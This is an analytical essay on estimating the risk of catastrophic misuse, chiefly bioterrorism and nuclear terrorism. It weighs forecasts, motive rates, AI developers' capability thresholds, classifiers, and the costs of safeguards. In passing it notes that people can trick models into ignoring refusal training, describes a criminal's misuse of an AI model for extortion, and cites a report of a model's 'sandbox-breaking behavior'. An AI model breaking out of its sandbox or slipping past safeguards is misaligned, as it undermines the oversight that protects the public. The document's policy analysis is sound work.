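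Besides the rate of attacks, controls can change which targets attackers choose and how much harm they do. Miller and Hayward note that some attackers may move to easier targets. Jenkins and Butterworth think that authorities can't prevent vehicle attacks but can reduce the number of deaths. In that case, the number of attempts might hardly change, while the average harm per attempt falls.

Amodei's remark that a rare motive "only has to materialize once" is most persuasive when a single success would be catastrophic and no warning comes first, because imitators and new controls would then come too late to make much difference. A pandemic could meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because most attempts at something difficult fail, and a failed attempt could serve as a warning. If one attempt in ten succeeds, there will be nine failures on average before the first success.

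Those failures could be enough to prevent a catastrophe if people notice them and respond. Suppose that half of all failures come to light, and that the first discovery leads to controls that stop every later attempt. The chance that a success comes before any discovery is then

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

however many people are willing to try. Real controls would be less effective than that, and the many plots missing from official records may give no warning. Even a visible warning may not lead to enough action, since the 16 vehicle attacks in the 35 years to 2007 did not prevent the later wave.

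## How have earlier estimates and forecasts fared?

Righetti's estimate is too recent to check against events. Estimates of nuclear terrorism can be compared with two decades of events, and they use similar arithmetic, combining the number of willing groups, the rate of attempts and the chance of success.

### Two calculations of nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, calculates how likely terrorists are to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world. Some earlier models had tied the risk to the number of sites that terrorists could steal from. Bunn starts with the number of groups, because a few groups can make only a few attempts however many sites there are. He offers these values as one plausible example:

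| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups that want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one | 2 |
| Chance that each group makes a serious attempt in a given year | 30% |
| Chance of acquiring a weapon or what is needed to make one (average of four approaches) | 20% |
| Chance of then having a bomb that works | 40% |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 70% |

The last three values multiply to 5.6%, the chance that an attempt ends in an explosion. Two groups at 30% each make 0.6 attempts a year, so

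yearly chance = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%

Over ten years that comes to 29%. Bunn puts the damage from an explosion at $4 trillion, which makes the expected cost $1.17 trillion per decade.

Known attempts suggest a lower rate than the 30% per group per year that Bunn uses. He counts three to six in 15 years, or 10% to 20% per group per year if there were two groups for most of that time. He chose the higher figure to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone, the ten-year chance would be between 11% and 21%.

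The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is vanishingly small. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) lists 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to carry out a nuclear attack by the most likely route. In a related article, *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he gives them a 50% chance at each obstacle, which he considers generous. Their chance of overcoming all 20 is then less than one in a million. With a one in three chance at each obstacle, which he considers somewhat more realistic, it is less than one in three billion.

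Most of the disagreement comes from the number of stages. Bunn has three stages after the decision to try, and Mueller has 20.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of passing 3 stages | Chance of passing 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 3.7% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 12.5% | 1 in 1 million |
| 87% | 66% | 6% |

With three stages, Mueller's one-in-three chance at each stage would give a result close to Bunn's 5.6%. With 20 stages, the average chance at each would have to be about 87% to give Bunn's result.

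Giving all 20 stages the same 50% chance risks the multiple-stage fallacy. Many of Mueller's obstacles involve keeping everyone loyal or keeping the project secret. A group that has already done both several times will probably do so again, so 50% is too low for the later stages.

Mueller's calculation also assumes that a group gets only one attempt at each obstacle. If a group could try each obstacle twice, a 50% chance of overcoming it would become 75%, and the chance of overcoming all 20 would be about one in 300, over 3,000 times higher. Some failures, such as an arrest, end a project, but others only delay it.

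Bunn's estimate could still be wrong. His 40% chance of having a working bomb is a single judgement about a long and difficult task. Mueller cites two senior physicists at a Swiss laboratory who concluded that a non-state group could hardly build a bomb. If they are right, 40% is far too high. Halving both the 40% and the chance of acquisition would reduce Bunn's ten-year estimate from 29% to 8%.

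The two men also disagree about how many groups would try. Mueller expects terrorists to give up once they consider the obstacles. He cites evidence from a computer al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan that the group had set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction. Bunn accepts that groups make fewer attempts when they expect to fail. An analyst who overestimates the chance of success is therefore likely to overestimate the number of attempts too, and the two errors multiply.

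Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that published estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They treat the lowest and highest figures as yearly chances, but the lowest is Mueller's estimate of the chance of success per attempt, and the highest is a forecast for a decade. If both are converted to yearly chances, using Bunn's figure of 0.6 attempts a year to convert Mueller's, they still differ by a factor of about 400 million.

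Downes and Hobbs object to the method as well as the numbers. Engineers developed this kind of model for machines, but terrorists, unlike machines, can change their plans. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists switched to other attacks and the overall effect was close to zero. The method is also circular, because an analyst needs to understand a group's whole strategy to estimate how likely it is to choose a particular approach, and that strategy is what the model is supposed to reveal.

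They conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant data for anyone to give it a meaningful probability. They still think models can help people see where they disagree, as the comparison of Bunn and Mueller does. But even when nobody can measure a probability, events can rule out some values for it.

### What the forecasters predicted

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known forecast of nuclear terrorism in a 2004 book. He backed it with bets, which he lost. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018) defends the forecast and repeats it for the following decade. The table compares it with other forecasts that specified dates.

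| Forecast | Predicted event | Stated chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Richard Lugar's survey of about 85 experts, 2004–05 | A nuclear explosion somewhere in the world, probably by terrorists | 29% on average | Ten years |
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb | More likely than not | To the end of 2014 |
| Allison, 2018 | The same | 51% or more | 2015 to the end of 2024 |
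| The physicist Richard Garwin, 2007 | A nuclear explosion in an American or European city | 20% a year | No end date |
| US commission on weapons of mass destruction, 2008 | Terrorists use such a weapon somewhere in the world | More likely than not, unless the world acts decisively | To the end of 2013 |
| US National Intelligence Council, 2004 | A bioterrorist attack | Likely | By 2020 |
| Rees, in a bet with Steven Pinker | "Bioterror or bioerror" causes a million casualties in one event | None given | Starting by the end of 2020 |

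No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb, but that doesn't discredit all the nuclear forecasts equally. If the Lugar survey's 29% was right, there was a 71% chance that nothing would happen. Bunn's example also gives 29%, which he says is a coincidence. North Korea's nuclear tests would count as explosions under a literal reading of the survey's wording, though the experts presumably meant attacks.

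Garwin's forecast did much worse. At 20% a year, the chance of no explosion in the 19 years after 2007 is about 1.4%.

Allison compares his first forecast to a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads. We learn very little about such a coin from one toss that lands tails, and he argues that it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to prove him wrong. That is roughly right if proof means a result with less than a 5% chance under his forecast, which would take five quiet decades. But even two quiet decades are some evidence against it. They have a 24% chance if Allison is right and a 98% chance if the risk is 1% per decade, so they favour the lower figure by about four to one.

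Allison also says that his first forecast assumed no major new precautions. Governments have since removed weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and the United States has killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. He asks whether the world was lucky or reduced the risk. A decade without an attack isn't enough to tell, because it is consistent with both a high risk that precautions reduced and a risk that was always low.

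The commission's forecast is harder to assess. Mueller points out that the world hardly ever acts decisively, so the forecast's condition was unlikely to be met. He also notes that "weapon of mass destruction" can mean almost anything, and American prosecutors had used the term for hand grenades. Under a definition that broad, the forecast was nearly certain to come true. But if the commission meant an attack that caused mass death, none had happened by the end of 2013.

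*Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2006) reports that the National Intelligence Council expected most terrorist attacks to remain conventional but thought a bioterrorist attack was likely by 2020. As summarized there, the forecast sets no minimum number of deaths for an attack to count. Small incidents happen often enough that this was an almost safe prediction. Predicting a mass-casualty attack by 2020 would have been much bolder, but that prediction would have been wrong.

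Rees's bet was more precise. It required the million casualties to occur within six months and defined "bioerror" as an accident as harmful as an attack. COVID-19 was easily large enough, so Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker should win if it spread naturally from animals to people. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about which happened. Even a win for Rees would be evidence about accidents rather than about how many people want to cause mass death.

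These forecasts shouldn't count as many separate failures. Several covered the same event over nearly the same years, so a single decade without that event counts against all of them.

### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose that 30 years pass without a catastrophic attack, and that the yearly chance was constant throughout.

| True yearly chance | Chance of 30 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 96% |
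| 1% | 74% |
| 3.4% | 35% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, the record rules out only yearly chances above about 10%. The probability of seeing this record is 96% if the yearly chance is 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, and 74% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by a factor of 1.3. An analyst who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should now give 0.15% a probability of 56%. It would take about 350 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

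The record is more useful against high estimates than low ones. Suppose an analyst initially thinks that annual risks of 0.15%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, for an average of 3.7%. After 30 years without catastrophic misuse, the 10% figure is only about 2% likely to be right, and the average falls to 0.75%. Nearly all of that fall comes from the 10% figure becoming less likely, and the analyst has learned little about whether 0.15% or 1% is right.

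A few failed attempts don't help much in estimating the chance of success. If all six of the attempts Bunn allows for failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Six failures have a 71% chance under Bunn's estimate of 5.6% and are almost certain under Mueller's estimate of one in a million. That makes them only 1.4 times as likely under Mueller's estimate as under Bunn's, although the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 60,000.

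Forecasts of attempts are also hard to check, because many plots never become public. In 2003 John Negroponte, then the US ambassador to the United Nations, saw a high probability that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years.

The record is an even weaker guide to the future if the number of capable people grows. Suppose 100,000 people were capable throughout the 30 years without a successful attack, which makes 3 million person-years. The rate could still be as high as one successful attack per million capable people per year, or one attack every ten years. If a million people became capable, the same rate would mean one attack a year.

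Anyone who believes that capability has been widespread for decades must also accept that the record is evidence of a low rate of successful attacks per capable person. If a million people were capable for all 30 years, the limit would be ten times lower, at 0.1 successes per million people per year. Koblentz wrote in *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2010) that globalization was already spreading the knowledge, expertise and equipment needed for biological weapons. If that produced many capable people, the lack of successful attacks since then is evidence that few of them would carry one out. If it produced few, the lack of attacks is weak evidence about motive, but it suggests that capability is spreading more slowly than people feared.

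### The sceptical case and the reply

Mueller argues more broadly that experts have predicted nuclear disaster for decades and been wrong. In 1960 a prominent commentator called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. In 1974 a scientist expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. At that rate, the expected number by now would be at least ten, and the chance of none would be less than one in 20,000.

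Mueller chose these examples because they were alarming and wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. But Allison, who disagrees with him about the risk, acknowledges a similar gap between expectations and events. He recalls that after September 2001 almost nobody would have bet on the United States going 16 years without another terrorist attack that killed more than 100 people. He doubts that analysts understand terrorism well.

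Allison attributes the quiet years to terrorists' lack of organisational and technical skill, as motives, means and targets were plentiful. He writes that the picture could change overnight if they gained those skills. If he is right, the quiet years are a poor guide to a world in which AI supplies the missing skills, though AI would have to help with organisation as well as technical knowledge.

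The philosopher David Thorstad's essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* criticises estimates of biological risk, mainly claims that engineered pandemics could destroy humanity. One example is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century. Thorstad argues that such claims need detailed evidence, and that general points about advancing technology and a few malicious groups don't provide it.

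His criticism is strongest for extinction, because an attack would have to reach almost everyone, including people in remote places. It is weaker for Righetti's threshold of 10,000 deaths, which an epidemic could pass without coming near extinction. But the demand for evidence also applies to Righetti's estimates of motive and of the chance of an epidemic, which are judgements that outsiders can't fully check.

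Defenders of such estimates reply that the frequency of past events can't show how large a rare risk is. An event with a 0.15% yearly chance would be missing from most records several centuries long, so both believers and sceptics should expect 30 years without one. Small yearly risks also add up. In Allison's example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism becomes about 40% over 50 years, and a 10% chance becomes 99.5%. A small chance can also justify a large expense. Bunn calculates that even a 1% chance per decade would have an expected cost of $40 billion.

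Mueller accepts that governments should consider consequences as well as probabilities, but thinks some probabilities are low enough to ignore. He points out that Britain could kill millions of Americans with its submarine-launched missiles at any time, but hardly anyone worries about it. That reassurance comes entirely from Britain's lack of a motive, and nobody can assess the motives of lone actors with anything like the same confidence.

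The defenders' reply doesn't support any particular number, because although it explains how a high estimate can be consistent with a quiet record, a low estimate is just as consistent with it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee decided that a formal assessment of future biological threats could be "an exercise in futility" because technology was changing so fast, and proposed a way of thinking about the threats instead. Anyone who gives a number has to defend it with evidence about its parts, such as how often people try and how often they succeed at each stage.

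### Cybercrime, where attempts are common

Cybercrime, by contrast, has many recorded cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, down from 880,000 in 2023. Reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. With so many cases, chance alone would change the number of complaints by only about 0.1% from year to year, so even a small change in the underlying rate would be visible.

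The cause of a change is much harder to identify. Losses could have grown because AI made scams more convincing, because criminals chose richer victims, or because more people reported large losses. The totals also include many frauds that need little technical skill. By contrast, payments to ransomware gangs, which lock or steal data until the victim pays, fell by about a third in 2024, according to an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. More victims refused to pay, and the police disrupted some of the largest gangs, so victims and police can reduce the harm even while attackers' tools improve.

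Individual cases give better evidence that AI helps criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude in a campaign to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. This case suggests AI can let one person do work that would otherwise take a team. It doesn't show how many of those attacks would have happened without AI, or whether total crime rose.

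So even with hundreds of thousands of incidents a year, it is unclear whether cheaper AI capability has raised the number or severity of attacks. The rate of mass killing would be nearly impossible to observe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic rose sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in the next ten years.

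## How do AI developers and governments use the argument to set thresholds and safeguards?

AI developers have to decide how tightly to restrict a model before there is any record of attacks from which to judge how dangerous it is. Many commit to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an "if-then" commitment. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk.

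### Why help for novices and help for experts are separate

A model that helps novices increases the number of capable people. A model that helps experts can increase the number of deaths per attack, because a few people could then make something worse than any existing weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for each. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background, so CB-1 covers people like the 20 million graduates in Righetti's model.

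A model reaches the second threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match the threat more closely.

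CB-2 also affects the number of capable people. Suppose 300 specialists can do the work and each has a 0.3-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year, which is Righetti's rate for biologists. That comes to about one attempt every 11,000 years. If a model let another 30,000 biologists do the work, that would rise to about one every 110 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since teams that share the motive are rarer than individuals who have it, and a rich team might hire a specialist who doesn't know what the work is for.

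OpenAI made a similar division in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single threshold.

| | Help for people with little training or few resources | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help with weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: replacing scarce specialists in developing new weapons |
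| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices to create known threats | "Critical": helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |

None of the three developers puts a number on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and even a small change could matter. If the share of graduates who could do the laboratory work in Righetti's model rose from 1% to 1.5%, and 26% of them could also do the rest, the number of capable people would rise by 26,000. That is more than the total number of capable biologists in his baseline. Yet a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have almost no chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point.

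The thresholds also depend on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed comparison helps because if developers compared each new model only with its rivals, each developer could truthfully claim that its model added little, even as the help available to everyone kept growing.

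### What recent assessments found

Anthropic's assessments in 2026 all reached the same conclusion, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's confidence that the model is below CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | "A much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
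| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Threshold still not reached |

In the June assessment, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The judgement on Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic thought disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2.

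The CB-1 label is partly a precaution. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Amodei gives a more definite estimate, writing that by mid-2025 models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial from the same summer are consistent with either a doubling on a typical task or no effect. In July 2025, OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High level in biology, and it also described that decision as a precaution.

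Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for not explaining what result would have put the model above it. In the test results he quotes, 27 of the 32 participants in two scenarios thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

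These results are consistent with Anthropic's decision, because saving an expert's time is different from replacing an expert's judgement. But Anthropic hasn't said what feasibility score would count as reaching CB-2, so outsiders can't tell how close the model is to it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. Its main concern is that the decision depends on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders test the model for other risks.

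### Does anyone count the attackers?

None of these assessments requires an estimate of how many people want to cause mass death. Developers can test how much a model helps volunteers, but those tests don't measure how many people have a motive.

The motive rate matters when a developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Unlike CB-1 and CB-2, this standard depends on motive, because no model could make such harm more likely if nobody wanted to cause it.

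Governments are better placed than developers to estimate the number of motivated and capable people. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 recommends that developers describe the kinds of people who might misuse a model and how much it would help them. A developer could write this description without estimating how many of these people exist or how often they try to misuse a model.

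The British government's National Risk Register uses a method closer to the argument's arithmetic. It rates each risk by likelihood and impact, and bases the likelihood of a malicious attack on the attackers' intent and capability and their targets' vulnerability. Righetti thinks the AI advance in his scenario would move epidemics caused by lone actors into a more serious category in such frameworks.

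Developers see some attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) identifies the people as scientists.

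These cases can't be used to estimate how common motive is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and it isn't clear that anyone involved wanted to kill people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users don't announce such a plan "in a comic book kind of way". The same question can come from someone working on a vaccine or a weapon. The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's finding that 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states included about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

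The five cases are weak evidence for Righetti's assumption that experts are more likely than novices to make an attempt. Scientists use AI for biology far more often than other people do, so they would make up most of the detected cases even if their motive rate were average. Some of the activity also came from state programmes, which his model leaves out.

### Is an expected loss the same as severe harm?

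Righetti's calculation connects a capability test to a developer's definition of harm. He estimates that the AI advance he considers would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $105 billion. He concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which he gives as $100 billion.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Twelve thousand deaths would meet the first condition. The $105 billion wouldn't clearly meet the second, and it is a value placed on lives rather than economic damage.

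A more important difficulty is that 12,000 deaths a year is an average, while OpenAI's definition is most naturally read as describing harm that actually happens. Most years would have no such deaths, and a year with an epidemic would have about 2.5 million. Three hypothetical risks show how much this difference can matter. The second uses Righetti's increase of 0.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic.

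| Added risk | Expected deaths per year | Thousands of deaths on average? | Thousands of deaths in one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 separate killings every year | 12,000 | Yes | No |
| A 0.9% yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths | 22,500 | Yes | Yes |
| A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths | 2.5 | No | Yes |

(The second row exceeds Righetti's 12,000 because his figure is a difference between medians.)

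If the definition concerns events, the third risk qualifies, and a developer would have to guard against a disaster expected once in a million years. Words such as "meaningful" presumably exclude such cases, but that implies a minimum probability, which nobody has stated. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law also sets no minimum probability.

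If the definition refers to average harm, whether a model meets it depends on the motive rate. If motive rates were thirty times lower, which Righetti's evidence allows, his estimate of 12,000 deaths would fall to 400 and the loss would be about $3.5 billion. The same model, with the same test results, would then be far below the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold explicitly refers to expected harm, so applying it literally would require an estimate of how often people try to cause such harm.

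A developer could avoid some of this confusion by stating both a minimum number of deaths and a minimum increase in their probability, but it would still need a motive rate to calculate that increase. Righetti sets the threshold by the share of novices who succeed in a trial. The trial doesn't measure motive, but the motive rate still affects where the threshold should be.

### What each safeguard changes

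Safeguards reduce different factors in the formula, so they protect against different attackers.

| Safeguard | Main factor it reduces | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals and classifiers | Number of people AI makes capable | People who need help from that model |
| Screening of gene synthesis orders | Chance of completing the work | People who need to order genetic material, with or without AI |
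| Law enforcement | Chance of finishing without being caught, and perhaps the number of attempts | Anyone whose preparations are visible |
| Public-health defences | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and deaths if it does | Everyone, including people who cause accidents |

A classifier is a separate program that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Amodei describes it as a second line of defence, because people can trick any model into ignoring its training to refuse. He also supports requiring gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to check orders for dangerous sequences, since no US federal law does so. He sees this screening as a way to add to AI safeguards rather than replace them.

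Amodei is less hopeful about public-health defences, which include early detection, cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and faster vaccines. Like Sotos, he doubts that a response would reach enough people in time. But the formula makes clear that these defences have the advantage of reducing deaths even if nobody knows who the attacker is, how common the motive is or whether AI was involved.

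Using Righetti's yearly probabilities and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the effects after the AI advance would be roughly as follows.

| Safeguards | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 26,000 |
| AI safeguards that remove all the added risk | 3,750 |
| Screening and policing that halve the chance of success | 13,000 |
| Public-health defences that halve the deaths | 13,000 |
| The AI and public-health safeguards together | 1,900 |

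Even perfect AI safeguards would leave 3,750 deaths a year, because some people are capable of causing them without AI. The other safeguards also reduce those deaths, and public-health defences would save lives in natural epidemics too.

Because the factors multiply, several mediocre safeguards can together work as well as a good one. Halving each of three factors reduces expected deaths by 87.5%. This assumes each safeguard works as well on the people who got past the others, but those people may be more capable than average.

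### When attackers have two routes

A safeguard on one model doesn't affect people who use another. Suppose a guarded model blocks 99% of would-be attackers who use it, but a fifth of all would-be attackers use an equally capable model with no safeguards. The share who still get help is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

so the risk from AI help falls by 79%, not 99%. Nearly all of what remains comes from the unguarded model.

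| Share blocked by the guarded model | Share of attackers using the unguarded model | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 10% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% |

Making the guarded model ten times harder to misuse reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point, while halving the share of attackers who use the unguarded model reduces it by ten percentage points. A mediocre safeguard on a model that 90% of attackers use is therefore slightly better than an excellent one on a model that 80% use.

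The example assumes that blocked people give up. If half of them switched to the unguarded model, the risk would fall by only 40%, and if all of them switched, it wouldn't fall at all. If nobody switched and the unguarded model were only half as helpful, the risk would fall by 89%. The value of safeguards therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The 79% also applies only to the risk that AI adds. In Righetti's model, the baseline risk of 0.15% would remain, so the total yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 1.05% to about 0.34%, a reduction of 68%. A safeguard that blocks 99% of dangerous requests doesn't necessarily stop 99% of attackers. One person may make many requests, but a difficult project may also need many answers, so the share of attackers stopped could be higher or lower than 99%.

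*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The risk depends more on the number of people than on the number of conversations. If 100,000 contractors had access and made attempts at Righetti's baseline rate for graduates, they would make 0.003 attempts a year. The gap probably led to no attacks, but it shows that test results can overstate how much of a company's traffic a classifier protects.

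Competition between developers creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two equally capable models each attract half of all attackers, who switch freely when blocked. If only one developer adds safeguards, the risk doesn't fall. If both block 99% of attempts, and the chances of getting past the two are independent, the risk falls by about 98%, even though an attacker can try each model once. Each developer can therefore correctly argue that acting alone would achieve little.

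Anthropic uses a version of this reasoning to justify changing its policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The argument may be right, but AI companies also have a commercial reason to find it convincing.

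Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei fears that the potential saving will tempt competitors to drop theirs. He wants governments to start by requiring developers to disclose their risks and precautions, as laws in California and New York do. More specific rules could follow once the risks are clearer, and he thinks it may soon be time for rules on biological weapons.

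### What restrictions cost

The case for restricting access early is that the first proof of danger could be an attack. A developer can loosen a classifier that turns out to be too strict, but it can't undo an epidemic or take back a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei thinks the possible consequences are so severe that there is no choice but to act.

The argument against such restrictions is that nearly everyone they affect is innocent. Suppose a million biologists use a model, and would-be attackers are as common among them as in Righetti's baseline. The expected number who attempt an attack in a given year would be 0.3. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the biologists, it would interrupt 10,000 people, or about 33,000 for each expected attacker. Some of them would be working on vaccines, treatments or ways to detect outbreaks, so restrictions can weaken defences that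 reduce deaths no matter who attacks.

Anthropic's recent models show both the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users and how much a developer can reduce it. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Fable for general use with strict safeguards and Mythos for approved organisations with looser ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged in June that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of them. Biologists could trigger them much more often without raising that average much, because they are a small share of users.

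*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% but kept restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If the two reductions compound, about 91% of the original blocks are gone. Most biology research tasks still trigger a block, but the user then gets an answer from Claude Opus 5 instead of a refusal.

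Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If that is right, and if the August change was equally harmless, most of the blocks in June prevented nothing dangerous. Critics can reasonably call them a large, unnecessary burden on users. Supporters can reply that the company learned which blocks were unnecessary while the model was in use, and that starting with loose safeguards would have been riskier.

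Whether the remaining restrictions are worthwhile depends heavily on the motive rate. Suppose they prevent 79% of the added deaths in Righetti's scenario and cost a million researchers $5,000 each in lost work every year, or $5 billion a year in total.

| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's reported figures | $83 billion | $5 billion |
| Motive rates thirty times lower | $2.8 billion | $5 billion |
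| Means instead of medians | Over $300 billion | $5 billion |

The cost is invented, but the range of benefits comes from the uncertainty in Righetti's estimates. Anyone confident that restrictions are, or aren't, worth their cost is therefore probably relying on a belief about motive that the evidence doesn't settle. Anthropic says its staff debate the size of the risk and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

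Developers can reduce the burden of safeguards on legitimate users without settling that debate by exempting people they have checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. Such exemptions should be fairly safe if, as Amodei believes, experts rarely have the motive for catastrophic misuse, but on Righetti's assumption they give the most help to the group most likely to attempt it.

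Even then, the number of people is small. If 10,000 approved biologists made attempts at Righetti's rate, and access to the model doubled their laboratory success rate from 20% to 40%, the exemption would add about one epidemic in 12,000 years. The estimate could be much too low if the model also helped them make something deadlier, which CB-2 is meant to catch. Checking applicants should reduce the risk, but a background check can't detect a motive that someone has kept private or hasn't yet formed.
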